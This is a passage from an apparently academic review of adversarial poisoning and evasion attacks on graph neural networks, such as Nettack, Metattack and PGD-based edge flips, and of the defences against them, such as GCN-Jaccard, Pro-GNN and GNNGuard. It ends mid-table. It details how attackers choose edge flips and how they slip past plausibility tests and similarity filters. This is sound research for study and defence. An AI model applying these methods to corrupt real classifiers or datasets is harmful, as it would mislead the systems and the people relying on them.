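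The target's row has non-zero entries only for nodes within two links of it, so each candidate needs few updates. Word changes are even easier to score because the surrogate is linear in X, so its gradient gives the exact effect of each change. In each round, Nettack compares the best edge flip with the best word change and makes the more harmful one. Because the search is greedy, it can miss flips that do harm only in combination.

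### Keeping the changes plausible

A budget on its own would permit changes that stand out, so Zügner and colleagues also required the altered graph to pass two tests.

One test concerns degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), a power law. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent from the n nodes whose degree dᵢ is at least some minimum d_min:

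α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

They then compare how well one common power law fits the original and altered degrees with how well two separate ones do:

Λ = 2·[ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together)]

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its estimated power law. (Zügner and colleagues later found a sign error in their published formula for ℓ and had corrected the paper and code by December 2021.) Nettack may make a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This limit seems extremely strict, because two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time.

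In practice the test is lenient. The altered graph is a copy of the original with a few degrees changed, rather than an independent draw, so the two sets of degrees are nearly identical. The test also covers the whole graph, so one paper going from three links to eight barely affects the result. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined this test and three others based on graph statistics, and found that they miss an attack until it has changed the graph severely.

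The other test applies to words that the attacker adds to a paper. It uses the chance of reaching the new word by picking one of the paper's original words at random, then moving at random to a word that occurs with it in at least one paper. Nettack may add the new word only if this chance is more than half the highest possible chance. For example, suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which occurs with 100 other words, and "approach", which occurs with 1,000. A new word that occurs with both has the highest possible chance, ½·(1/100 + 1/1,000) = 0.0055, so the threshold is 0.00275. A word that occurs only with "bayesian" passes at 0.005. A word that occurs only with "approach" fails at 0.0005, because occurring with a common word is weak evidence of topic. Nettack may always remove words.

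With the word test, Nettack most often changed the words "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian" in Cora-ML papers on neural networks, all common in that class. Without the test, the words it changed most often included "david", which no paper in the class contained.

### What Nettack achieved

Zügner and colleagues attacked Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They split each graph at random five times, with labels for 20% of the nodes. In each split they chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. After each attack they trained the victim model ten times on the altered graph and counted how often it still labelled the target correctly. Zügner and colleagues reported these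 shares:

| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PolBlogs | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

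Direct attacks on a GCN almost always worked, but the budget was generous. A paper with three links could undergo five flips, enough to cut off all its neighbours and add two new ones. The random baseline, which links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes, shows roughly how much the budget alone contributes. It lowered the share of targets the GCN classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.61 on Cora-ML and from 0.93 to 0.36 on PolBlogs. Random links probably hurt more on PolBlogs because it has only two classes, so all the new neighbours belong to the same wrong class, whereas in Cora-ML they are spread over six.

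Nettack still works with a much smaller budget, though less often. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom et al., 2026) tested it on Cora with one edge flip per target. After retraining, a GCN misclassified 33% of the targets, all of which it had labelled correctly before the attack.

Influencer attacks were far weaker. Zügner and colleagues randomly picked five of the target's neighbours as attacker nodes, and Nettack did slightly less damage on Cora-ML than random links attached directly to the target. On PolBlogs it had very little effect. The average blog has 27 links, so five neighbours make up a small part of what the GCN averages.

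Direct attacks worked almost as well on targets with many links as on those with few. The share of correct labels after the attack was 0.003 for targets with one to five links and 0.05 for those with 100 or more. But the budget grew with the degree, so the attacker could make 102 flips against a node with 100 links. Ngo and colleagues, who allowed at most five flips, found well-connected nodes much harder to attack, and they argue that Nettack's way of choosing targets neglects such nodes and so overstates success. They also found that Nettack depends on homophily. Of the seven attacks they compared on undefended models, it ranked first on homophilous graphs and second to last on graphs where linked nodes mostly differ in class.

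### Other victims and partial knowledge

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) classes Nettack as a grey-box attack because it has no access to the victim model. The last two columns of the table above show how well its changes transfer. Column Network, another GNN, withstood direct attacks somewhat better than the GCN. DeepWalk is less like the surrogate. It learns a vector for each node from the links alone, and a simple classifier then labels the nodes from those vectors.

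The DeepWalk result is also the clearest evidence in the table that edge flips alone can cause misclassification. Nettack could change both words and edges in the other tests, but it changed only edges here because DeepWalk ignores words. The share of correct labels still fell from 0.84 to 0.02. In attacks on the surrogate, edge flips alone also raised the loss more than word changes alone, and combining the two produced a misclassification after only about three changes.

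Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers who know only part of Cora-ML. They gave Nettack the target's neighbours, then worked outwards link by link up to a set share of the graph, and trained the surrogate on that part alone. Direct attacks still did considerable damage with 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers. The result is less surprising given that a two-layer GCN only uses features from within two links of the target. An influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and more flips.

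### Which links Nettack picks

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes Nettack's attack on one Cora-ML paper with three links. Nettack removed the link to a paper that shared some of the target's words and added links to two papers that shared none. It changed no words, although it could have. Wu and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The removed neighbour scored only 0.113, which evidently still counts as similar when the word lists are so sparse.

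The other attacks that Wu and colleagues studied also added links more often than they removed them, and they connected the target to nodes with different words and labels. The four-paper example suggests that this is because removing a link leaves the target's own words, which still support its class, while adding one brings in words that oppose it.

Nettack also tends to choose new neighbours that have few links, according to *DeepInsight* (2021). This fits the GCN, which gives more weight to neighbours with few links. On PolBlogs, which is denser and has fewer such nodes, Nettack tended instead to increase the number of neighbours that the target shares with other blogs. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the extended version of the Nettack paper, presents its own analysis of such patterns as a first step towards detecting attacks.

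### Why gradients misjudge flips

The gradient baseline in the table chooses flips using the gradient of the trained model with respect to A. Like HotFlip, it uses the slope at the starting point to estimate the effect of the whole change, here from 0 to 1.

The four-paper example shows how large the error in a gradient estimate can be. Give the new link a–v a strength x between 0 and 1, and let x count towards the degrees of both papers. At x = 0, the margin of t falls by 1.125 per unit of x. If that rate held, adding the link would lower the margin from 1 to −0.125 and the surrogate would misclassify t. The true margin is 0.35, because the rate slows as a stronger link raises the degrees of a and v, which lowers the weight of everything that passes between them. For t–v, the gradient estimate is −1.88 and the true margin is −0.35. The size of the error varies from flip to flip, so gradients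 can also rank flips in the wrong order.

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss and found that some gradients even had the wrong sign. A real GCN has another source of error that the linear surrogate lacks, its ReLUs. Wu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a ReLU at 0 is zero, although its output rises by 1 when its input goes from 0 to 1. They therefore add up gradients at several points between 0 and 1, a method known as integrated gradients. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, also sample intermediate edge strengths, but only for a shortlist of promising edges, because sampling every pair of nodes would take too long.

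How much these errors matter depends on the graph. On Cora-ML, the gradient baseline left 3% of targets correctly labelled and Nettack left 1%, so a rough estimate was nearly as good as an exact score at that budget. On PolBlogs, the gradient baseline left 41% correctly labelled and Nettack left 6%.

### Learning to attack by trial and error

Dai and colleagues wanted an attack that needs only the victim classifier's predicted labels. They treated the attack as a game of m moves, each of which adds or deletes one edge. After the last move, the attacker receives a reward of 1 if the classifier mislabels the target node and −1 if it does not. Earlier moves bring no reward, so the attacker has to learn which of them help cause the mislabeling.

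For this they used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. A function Q(s, e) estimates the final reward if the attacker flips edge e in the current graph s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training adjusts Q until it satisfies

Q(s, e) = r(s, e) + max_{e′} Q(s′, e′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the graph after the flip. The attacker then always flips the edge with the highest Q.

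Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so Dai and colleagues split each move into two steps. One function scores nodes as the first end of the edge, and another scores them as the second end, given the first. On Cora this means 5,416 scores per move instead of 3.7 million. The attack, known as RL-S2V, uses graph neural networks for both functions, built on an earlier model named structure2vec. The attacker uses the same two functions for every target, so it can apply what it learned on some nodes to others.

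Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with a gradient attack, which needs full access to the victim, and with a genetic algorithm, which needs the victim's confidence scores. The genetic algorithm, which resembles the one Alzantot and colleagues used on text, keeps 100 altered graphs. Over ten rounds, it favours the graphs that most increase the victim's loss, combines the edges of pairs of graphs, and occasionally moves one end of a changed edge to another node.

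Some of the experiments used whole graphs rather than nodes. The victim model classified random graphs by whether they consisted of one, two or three separate pieces. A simple program can count the pieces, so Dai and colleagues could allow edge additions and still check that the right answer had not changed. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V reduced the accuracy of one victim from 92.6% to 61.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 59.5%. The genetic algorithm did better at every graph size and network depth they tried, though it also had more information. Most later attacks used gradients, until *EvA* (2025) revived genetic search with much better results.

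No program can check what a paper's correct label is after its links have changed, so for node classification Dai and colleagues allowed only the deletion of a single edge within two links of the target. They attacked a GCN on three citation networks and on Finance, a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent.

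| Attack | What the attacker needs from the victim | CiteSeer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | Nothing | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Gradient | Full access | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | Confidence scores | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | Predicted labels | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Trying every deletion | Predicted labels | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

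All three methods came within 1.2 percentage points of the best possible result. But so few edges lie this close to a target that Dai and colleagues could try them all, which makes these figures weak evidence of how well RL-S2V would search millions of possible additions.

RL-S2V's ability to attack new targets is a better argument for it. In a further test, it used what it had learned from other nodes to attack nodes about which it could not query the victim classifier. On Cora this lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletion and 70.8% for the best possible deletions. Deleting edges at random during training, a defence that takes little compute, made the attacks only about one percentage point less effective.

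Even the best single deletion fooled the GCN on only about 13% of the Cora papers it had labelled correctly. When Ngo and colleagues gave Nettack one flip of any kind against a fixed GCN, it succeeded on 30% of targets. The comparison is rough because the two groups chose their targets differently, but it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that attackers gain more from adding links. Dai and colleagues noted that two changes per target would have cut accuracy to 60% or less. They decided against allowing two because papers in these networks have so few links that deleting two might change the correct label. Nettack's budget, the target's degree plus two, allowed far larger changes, and neither of its plausibility tests checks whether the target's original label is still correct.

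## 2019: attacks that lower accuracy across the whole graph

Nettack and RL-S2V use their whole budget to attack one node. To lower accuracy across the whole graph, an attacker has to find a single set of edge flips that makes the classifier mislabel as many nodes as possible. The budget for such an attack is usually a share of the graph's edges, and 5% became a common choice. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented Metattack, the first poisoning attack on the overall accuracy of a node classifier.

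### Differentiating through training

Nettack keeps its surrogate's weights fixed, although the victim will later learn new weights from the altered graph. Metattack accounts for this training by adapting a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) chosen before training. If every training step is differentiable, one can calculate how the loss after training depends on a setting and follow the gradient to improve that setting. Zügner and Günnemann treated the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter and tuned it to make the trained model worse.

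Suppose training is plain gradient descent with learning rate α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α·∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A)

The training loss depends on A, so each step makes the weights depend on A too:

dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α · d/dA [∇_θ L_train(θₜ, A)]

After T steps, the loss L that the attacker wants to raise changes with A at the rate

∇ᵐᵉᵗᵃ = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T)·(dθ_T/dA)

This is the meta-gradient. Its first term is the direct effect of an edit on the predictions, which is the only effect that matters in an evasion attack. The second is the edit's effect on what the model learns.

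A toy model with one weight θ and one edge of strength a shows why the second term matters. The training loss is ½(θ − a)², which pulls θ towards a, and training starts from θ₀ = 0 with α = 0.5. Then θ₁ = 0.5a and θ₂ = 0.75a. If the attacker's loss is θ, the meta-gradient after two steps is 0.75. An attacker who holds the weight fixed at θ₂ gets a gradient of zero and concludes that changing the edge would have no effect.

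The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of the unlabelled nodes, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for the loss on those nodes. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model which fails on its own training data will probably fail elsewhere. Meta-Self first trains a surrogate on the original graph and records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes. It then raises the loss on those nodes, treating the predictions as if they were correct. The full procedure for Meta-Self is:

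1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and store its predicted labels.
2. Starting from new random weights, train the surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph and compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Score each pair. The score is the meta-gradient if the pair has no edge, and its negative if the pair has one.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

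Metattack's surrogate is Nettack's linear GCN with the softmax restored. Metattack also keeps Nettack's test on the degree distribution and never removes a node's last edge. Dropping the degree test made little difference to how much the attack lowered accuracy.

### The cost, and cheaper versions

With a budget of 5%, Metattack makes about 400 flips on Cora-ML and retrains the surrogate before each one, for a total of about 40,000 training steps. Memory is the tighter limit, because the attack needs a gradient for every entry of A (7.9 million for Cora-ML and 389 million for PubMed) and must also store the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Researchers found ways to attack much larger graphs only later.

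They also tested approximations that avoid differentiating through training. The crudest uses the ordinary gradient at the final weights, which keeps only the first term of the meta-gradient. A better one sums the ordinary gradients over all the training steps, treating the weights at each step as fixed. It doesn't require storing past weights or computing second derivatives. The gradients can come from the loss on labelled nodes, the loss on predicted labels, or both.

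The table gives error rates in per cent after each attack changed 5% of the edges and the victim model trained on the altered graph. DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a baseline that removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes, using the correct labels of all nodes.

| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PolBlogs | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, CiteSeer | DeepWalk, PolBlogs |
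|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 | 20.3 | 34.8 | 5.3 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Gradient at final weights | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| Summed gradients, labelled nodes | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 5.8 |
| Summed gradients, both losses | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 28.5 | 34.4 | 21.5 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 36.0 | 14.5 |
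| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 59.0 |

Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy the most on all three graphs. Taking the gradient at the final weights had almost no effect, as the toy model would suggest. Summing the gradients worked much better, and on CiteSeer one version beat Meta-Train. Giving Metattack the correct labels instead of predicted ones helped on PolBlogs but not on Cora-ML or CiteSeer, so an attacker loses little by using predicted labels.

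Meta-Self transferred inconsistently to DeepWalk, which does not use words. On PolBlogs, it raised DeepWalk's error to 59%, worse than random guessing between the two classes. On CiteSeer, Meta-Self had no effect, and DICE raised the error more.

The damage grows quickly with the share of edges changed. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 17.0% by changing 1% of edges, and to 34.5% by changing 10%. On PubMed, where Zügner and Günnemann used summed gradients, changing 5% of edges raised the error from 13.8% to 16.4%, about one point more than DICE did.

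### Spoiling the weights

Metattack works mainly by making the model learn bad weights. Zügner and Günnemann showed this with an attack that changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges. A model with weights trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. With weights trained on the poisoned graph, it scored only 52% even on the clean graph. The same edge changes would therefore have been nearly harmless as an evasion attack, where the model is trained on clean data and then frozen.

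A poisoned GCN can do worse than a model that ignores links. On CiteSeer, changing 5% of edges pushed both the GCN and Column Network below a logistic regression that uses only each paper's words. On Cora, the attack seems to need to change a larger share of edges. Jin and colleagues ran Metattack on Cora's largest connected component and measured a GCN accuracy of 83.1% before the attack, 76.7% with 5% of edges changed, 65.6% with 10% and 54.9% with 15%. The last figure is close to the 55.1% that Kipf and Welling's MLP baseline achieved on Cora with fewer training labels.

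The exact figures for large budgets are unreliable. With 20% of edges changed, Jin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 48.7%, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measured 32.0% on a graph of the same size.

### Turning flips into fractions

Metattack is greedy, so it never undoes a flip. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead let the attacker adjust all the flips at once. (This is not the Xu who reviewed attacks on images, graphs and text.) They replaced the yes-or-no decision to flip each pair of nodes with a number s between 0 and 1. If the pair has no edge, its entry in the adjacency matrix becomes s, and if it has one, the entry becomes 1 − s. The sum of these numbers can't exceed the budget. This is called a relaxation because it replaces a discrete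 problem with a continuous one, which can be optimized with gradients.

The attack then uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which was already popular for attacking image classifiers. Each round takes a gradient step that makes the predictions worse. This step may push some numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 or push their sum over the budget, so a projection then moves them to the nearest permitted point.

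Xu and colleagues proved that the projection has a simple form. It clips every number to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped numbers sum to more than the budget, it instead subtracts the same amount μ from each original number before clipping, with μ chosen so that the clipped numbers sum to the budget.

Suppose the budget is 2 and a gradient step has produced the values (1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2) for four candidate flips. Clipping gives (1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2), which adds up to 2.7 and exceeds the budget. Subtracting μ = 0.25 from the original values gives (1.05, 0.65, 0.35, −0.05), which clips to (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0) and adds up to 2. The attacker finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. Here the interval runs from −0.8 (the smallest value minus 1) to 1.3 (the largest value), and its midpoint happens to be 0.25.

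After 200 rounds, the attacker has to convert the fractional flips back to whole ones. Xu and colleagues treated each number as the probability of making that flip and drew 20 random sets of flips. They discarded the sets that were over budget and kept the most harmful of the rest. In the example, every draw includes the first flip, and the second and third are included with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35. About 23% of draws include all three flips and exceed the budget. The most likely result, at 42%, is the first flip plus the second.

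This method partly deals with two problems of earlier gradient attacks. The attacker recomputes the gradient in every round with all the other partial flips in place, so it takes interactions between flips into account. The attacker also computes the gradient at intermediate edge strengths, not only at the start. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the relaxation with PGD as the usual approach to attacks with a fixed budget, and rates it much better than greedy search.

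Xu and colleagues tried two losses, cross-entropy (the standard training loss) and the classification margin with a floor. Because of the floor, the attacker gains nothing by pushing a misclassified node further past the boundary.

### Attacking a model that retrains

The plain PGD attack is for evasion. For a model that can retrain, Xu and colleagues set up a contest in which the attacker chooses the flips s and the model chooses its weights W in response:

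max over s of [ min over W of L(s, W) ]

The min-max attack alternates between training the model for 20 steps on the currently altered graph and taking one projected gradient step against the new weights. It therefore adapts to retraining, but each attack step treats the weights as fixed, whereas Metattack differentiates through the training.

The table shows error rates in per cent on Cora and CiteSeer with 5% of edges changed. The greedy attack is a version of Meta-Self without retraining.

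| Attack | Fixed GCN, Cora | Fixed GCN, CiteSeer | Retrained GCN, Cora | Retrained GCN, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| PGD, margin | 27.8 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Min-max, margin | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

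PGD beat the greedy attack by about two to three percentage points against a fixed GCN. When the GCN was retrained, min-max and Meta-Self were about equal, with min-max slightly ahead on Cora and Meta-Self on CiteSeer. The retrained results are weaker evidence because the weights come from the alternating procedure and may not be the best the model could have learned. Xu and colleagues warned that poor weights could account for some of the errors.

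Meta-PGD, an attack in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), combines the two approaches. It uses Xu and colleagues' relaxation and computes its gradients through the training steps, as Metattack does.

Adversarial training defends against these attacks by finding weights that keep the loss low under the worst flips the attacker can find. On Cora, it cut the error under PGD from 28.0% to 22.0% without reducing accuracy on the clean graph. But the protection hardly extended beyond the budget used in training. A model trained against 5% changes had an error of 32.1% when the attacker made 10% changes, compared with 32.7% for an ordinary GCN. Later researchers disputed how much adversarial training helps.

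### Poisoning node embeddings

DeepWalk poses a different problem because part of its training isn't differentiable. It takes random walks through the graph, treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes, and learns similar vectors (embeddings) for nodes that often occur near each other in the walks. Changing one edge changes which walks are possible, but no gradient passes through the random sampling.

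Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoided the walks altogether. They relied on an earlier proof that DeepWalk in effect compresses a matrix of how often nodes occur together. The singular values of that matrix measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. An embedding with K dimensions keeps the K strongest patterns, so its loss comes from the rest:

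L = √(σ²_(K+1) + σ²_(K+2) + … + σ²_N)

The attacker wants to make this discarded remainder as large as possible. No training is left in the problem, but computing the singular values again for every candidate flip would take far too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore estimated them from the solutions of Au = λDu, where D holds the ordinary degrees, λ is an eigenvalue and u is its eigenvector. Flipping the edge between i and j changes λ by approximately

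Δλ = ±[2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)]

with a plus sign for adding the edge and a minus sign for removing it. Only the two nodes' own entries in u appear, so each estimate takes a handful of multiplications. If λ = 0.9 and the entries are 0.1 and −0.1, adding the edge lowers λ by 0.038. If both entries are 0.1, it raises λ by only 0.002. The formula also passes a simple check. A random walk always has an eigenvalue of 1 whose eigenvector has equal entries, and there the formula correctly gives no change.

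The attacker uses the new eigenvalues to compute upper bounds on the singular values, then uses those bounds to estimate the loss. The estimate leaves out a logarithm in the original matrix, but its correlation with the true loss over 20,000 candidate flips was still 0.90, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary gradient. The attacker scores every existing edge and a random sample of 20,000 absent ones, then makes the best flips all at once. Recomputing the eigenvalues as flips were made brought no benefit.

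On PolBlogs, adding 6% of edges cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. On Cora-ML, the attack beat the strongest simple baseline by only about five points. A version aimed at single nodes, limited to the node's degree plus three flips, caused errors on 78% of nodes on average, compared with 34% for random flips. The flips also transferred weakly to a GCN. Removing 500 edges from Cora-ML (6.3%) lowered the GCN's F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, by 2.3%, and removing 500 from CiteSeer (13.6%) lowered it by 8.6%.

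*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) used projected gradient descent to attack DeepWalk and a similar method, LINE. The attack aimed to mislead predictions of missing links rather than node classes.

### Why attackers link unlike nodes

Whole-graph attacks on GNNs mostly add edges, usually between nodes of different classes. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Meta-Self's flips added an edge between classes, 9.4% added one within a class, 15.3% removed one within a class, and 3.9% removed one between classes. When Jin and colleagues let each attack change 25% of Cora's edges, the relaxed attack added 1,269 edges and removed none, while Metattack added 981 and removed 287. They also found that the nodes Metattack connected usually had very few words in common.

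Zhu and colleagues proved this for a simplified case with a linear two-layer GNN, nodes of equal degree around the target, and features that indicate the class. They showed that in a homophilous graph, flipping a single link at the target raises the loss only if it reduces homophily, either by adding a link to another class or by removing one within the class. The converse is false, since many flips that reduce homophily do little harm.

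Their tests of Nettack with one flip per target agree with the proof. On Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, all 424 successful flips reduced homophily, and all but one added an edge.

These additions are effective for several reasons. A new edge affects every entry of the averaged vector, as Wu and colleagues pointed out, whereas changing one word affects a single entry, and other neighbours can easily mask that change. Zügner and Günnemann found that letting Metattack change words as well as edges on CiteSeer slightly reduced the error it caused, from 38.6% to 37.2% at the same budget. For an attacker targeting the whole graph, a new edge is also useful at both ends, because each node passes the wrong words to the other. If one of the nodes has a label, the model may learn to associate those words with the wrong class. There are also far more edges to add than to remove.

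Linking nodes of different classes at random is still a weak attack. DICE uses about half its budget on such links, so with a budget of 10% of Cora-ML's edges it adds roughly 400 of them, and it raised the GCN's error to 19.5%. Meta-Self raised the error to 24.5% with a 5% budget, which by the shares given above includes only about 285 links between classes. Zügner and Günnemann found that the edges Metattack added had only a slight tendency to join nodes that were far apart and had few links. They did not establish why those edges do so much damage. Bojchevski and Günnemann likewise found that neither degree nor centrality (a measure of an edge's importance in the network) identified the edges their attack chose.

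The pattern is less clear where linked nodes don't usually share a class. Zhu and colleagues proved that if both the target and its new neighbour have many links, an attacker on such a graph may do harm by *increasing* homophily. This case didn't arise in their tests on a Facebook network and a patent network, because Nettack almost always chose neighbours with one or two links. Only 50% of the successful flips on the Facebook network and 65% on the patent network joined nodes of different classes, but all of them joined nodes that the GCN *predicted* to be in different classes. The attack evidently depends on how the model classifies the new neighbour, whatever its correct label.

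Deletions can also matter more when the attacked model doesn't use word features. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on link prediction from DeepWalk embeddings, removing edges did more harm than adding them, although node classification on PolBlogs was more vulnerable to additions. But attacks on GNNs for citation networks tend to link dissimilar papers so consistently that many of the first defences looked for such links.

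## 2019 to 2022: defences that repair the graph, and the attacks designed to defeat them

### Deleting links between dissimilar papers

Wu and colleagues first tested a GCN on one Cora-ML paper whose links Nettack had altered. The GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When they let training adjust the strength of each link as well as the model's weights, the GCN classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Nettack had added all of the paper's links to papers that shared no words with it, and training weakened most of these links.

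Before the classifier is trained, the GCN-Jaccard defence deletes every link between two papers with no words in common, a fixed rule that requires no learning. This takes a few seconds and hardly affects accuracy on a clean graph (80.7% on Cora-ML, compared with 80.9% without it). When Nettack attacked 40 targets in each of Cora-ML and CiteSeer, the undefended GCN labelled only one correctly in each. With the defence, it labelled 24 correctly on Cora-ML and 31 on CiteSeer.

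An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by adding only links that pass. If two papers contain 20 words each and share one, their Jaccard index is 1/39, or about 0.026, so the defence keeps a link between them even if their subjects differ.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns

Entezari and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence that doesn't compare the papers' words. It uses the singular value decomposition to split the adjacency matrix A into simple patterns, whose strengths are the singular values σ. Papers with many links produce strong patterns, and a stray link between two obscure papers produces a weak one. Entezari and colleagues observed that Nettack mostly disturbs the weak patterns. Their defence, SVD-GCN, therefore keeps the r strongest patterns and trains a GCN on their sum:

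Aᵣ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The entries of Aᵣ are no longer just 0 and 1, so a link can be weakened or removed. SVD-GCN simplifies the feature matrix X in the same way.

### Learning a cleaner graph

Cleaning a graph before training has a drawback that Jin and colleagues pointed out: it takes no account of what the classifier needs and may remove normal links. Pro-GNN, which *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced, learns a new weighted adjacency matrix S together with the model. S starts as a copy of A. Training then alternates between improving the GCN's weights and adjusting S, with penalties that grow when

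- S moves away from A
- S links papers with different words
- S needs many patterns to describe it (high rank)
- S contains many links.

Pro-GNN reached 82.3% accuracy on Cora with 5% of the edges changed and 69.7% with 25% changed. Jin and colleagues' undefended GCN had already fallen to 48.7% when Metattack changed 20%. A two-stage version of Pro-GNN, which cleans the graph before training, reached 73.7% with 5% changed and 70.6% with 25% changed. Learning the graph and the model together therefore raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points under the smaller attack but lowered it by 0.9 points under the larger one.

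### Changing how the model averages

Other defences leave the graph as it is and change how the model combines neighbours. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) compares the current vectors of linked nodes in every layer. It drops links whose cosine similarity is below 0.1 and, among the rest, gives more weight to links between more similar nodes. It also carries over part of each link's weight from the previous layer so that the weights don't change too abruptly.

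Zhang and Zitnik reported that, under influencer attacks, GNNGuard raised accuracy by 22.6% on average compared with no defence, and by 8.77% compared with the best earlier defences. For one of the five GNNs they tested, the attack reduced accuracy on Cora from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard restored it to 66.5%, GCN-Jaccard to 52.0% and SVD-GCN to 42.5%.

The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues (2021) replaces the mean over a node's neighbours with an average that is less sensitive to outliers. If four neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in one entry of their vectors, the mean and median are both 1.05. If an attacker adds a fifth neighbour with −5, the mean falls to −0.16 but the median only falls to 1.0. A plain median ignores most of the data and is awkward to train with, so the Soft Median takes a weighted average in which a neighbour at distance c from the median gets a weight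 proportional to exp(−c/T). With T = 1, the false neighbour has almost no weight and the result is 1.04. The full defence, Soft-Median-GDC, also replaces each node's links with weighted links to up to 64 nodes in its wider neighbourhood.

This protection works only while the false neighbours are a minority. If the attacker adds five false neighbours to the original four, the median becomes −5 and the original neighbours become the outliers.

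### Choosing which nodes to label

A defender who has to pay for labels can also choose which nodes to label. Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, noticed that a GCN was more likely to be right about nodes with many neighbours in the training set. They tried two ways of picking the 10% of nodes to train on:

- StratDegree takes the nodes with the most links in each class, which assumes that the defender has some idea of the classes beforehand.
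- GreedyCover repeatedly takes the node with the most neighbours that still lack a labelled neighbour. When no such neighbours remain, it looks for those with only one labelled neighbour, and so on.

They then ran Nettack as an influencer attack on links and counted the flips it needed to make the GCN misclassify a given share of targets:

| Graph and share of targets | Random 10% | Random 30% | StratDegree | GreedyCover |
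|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, 50% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
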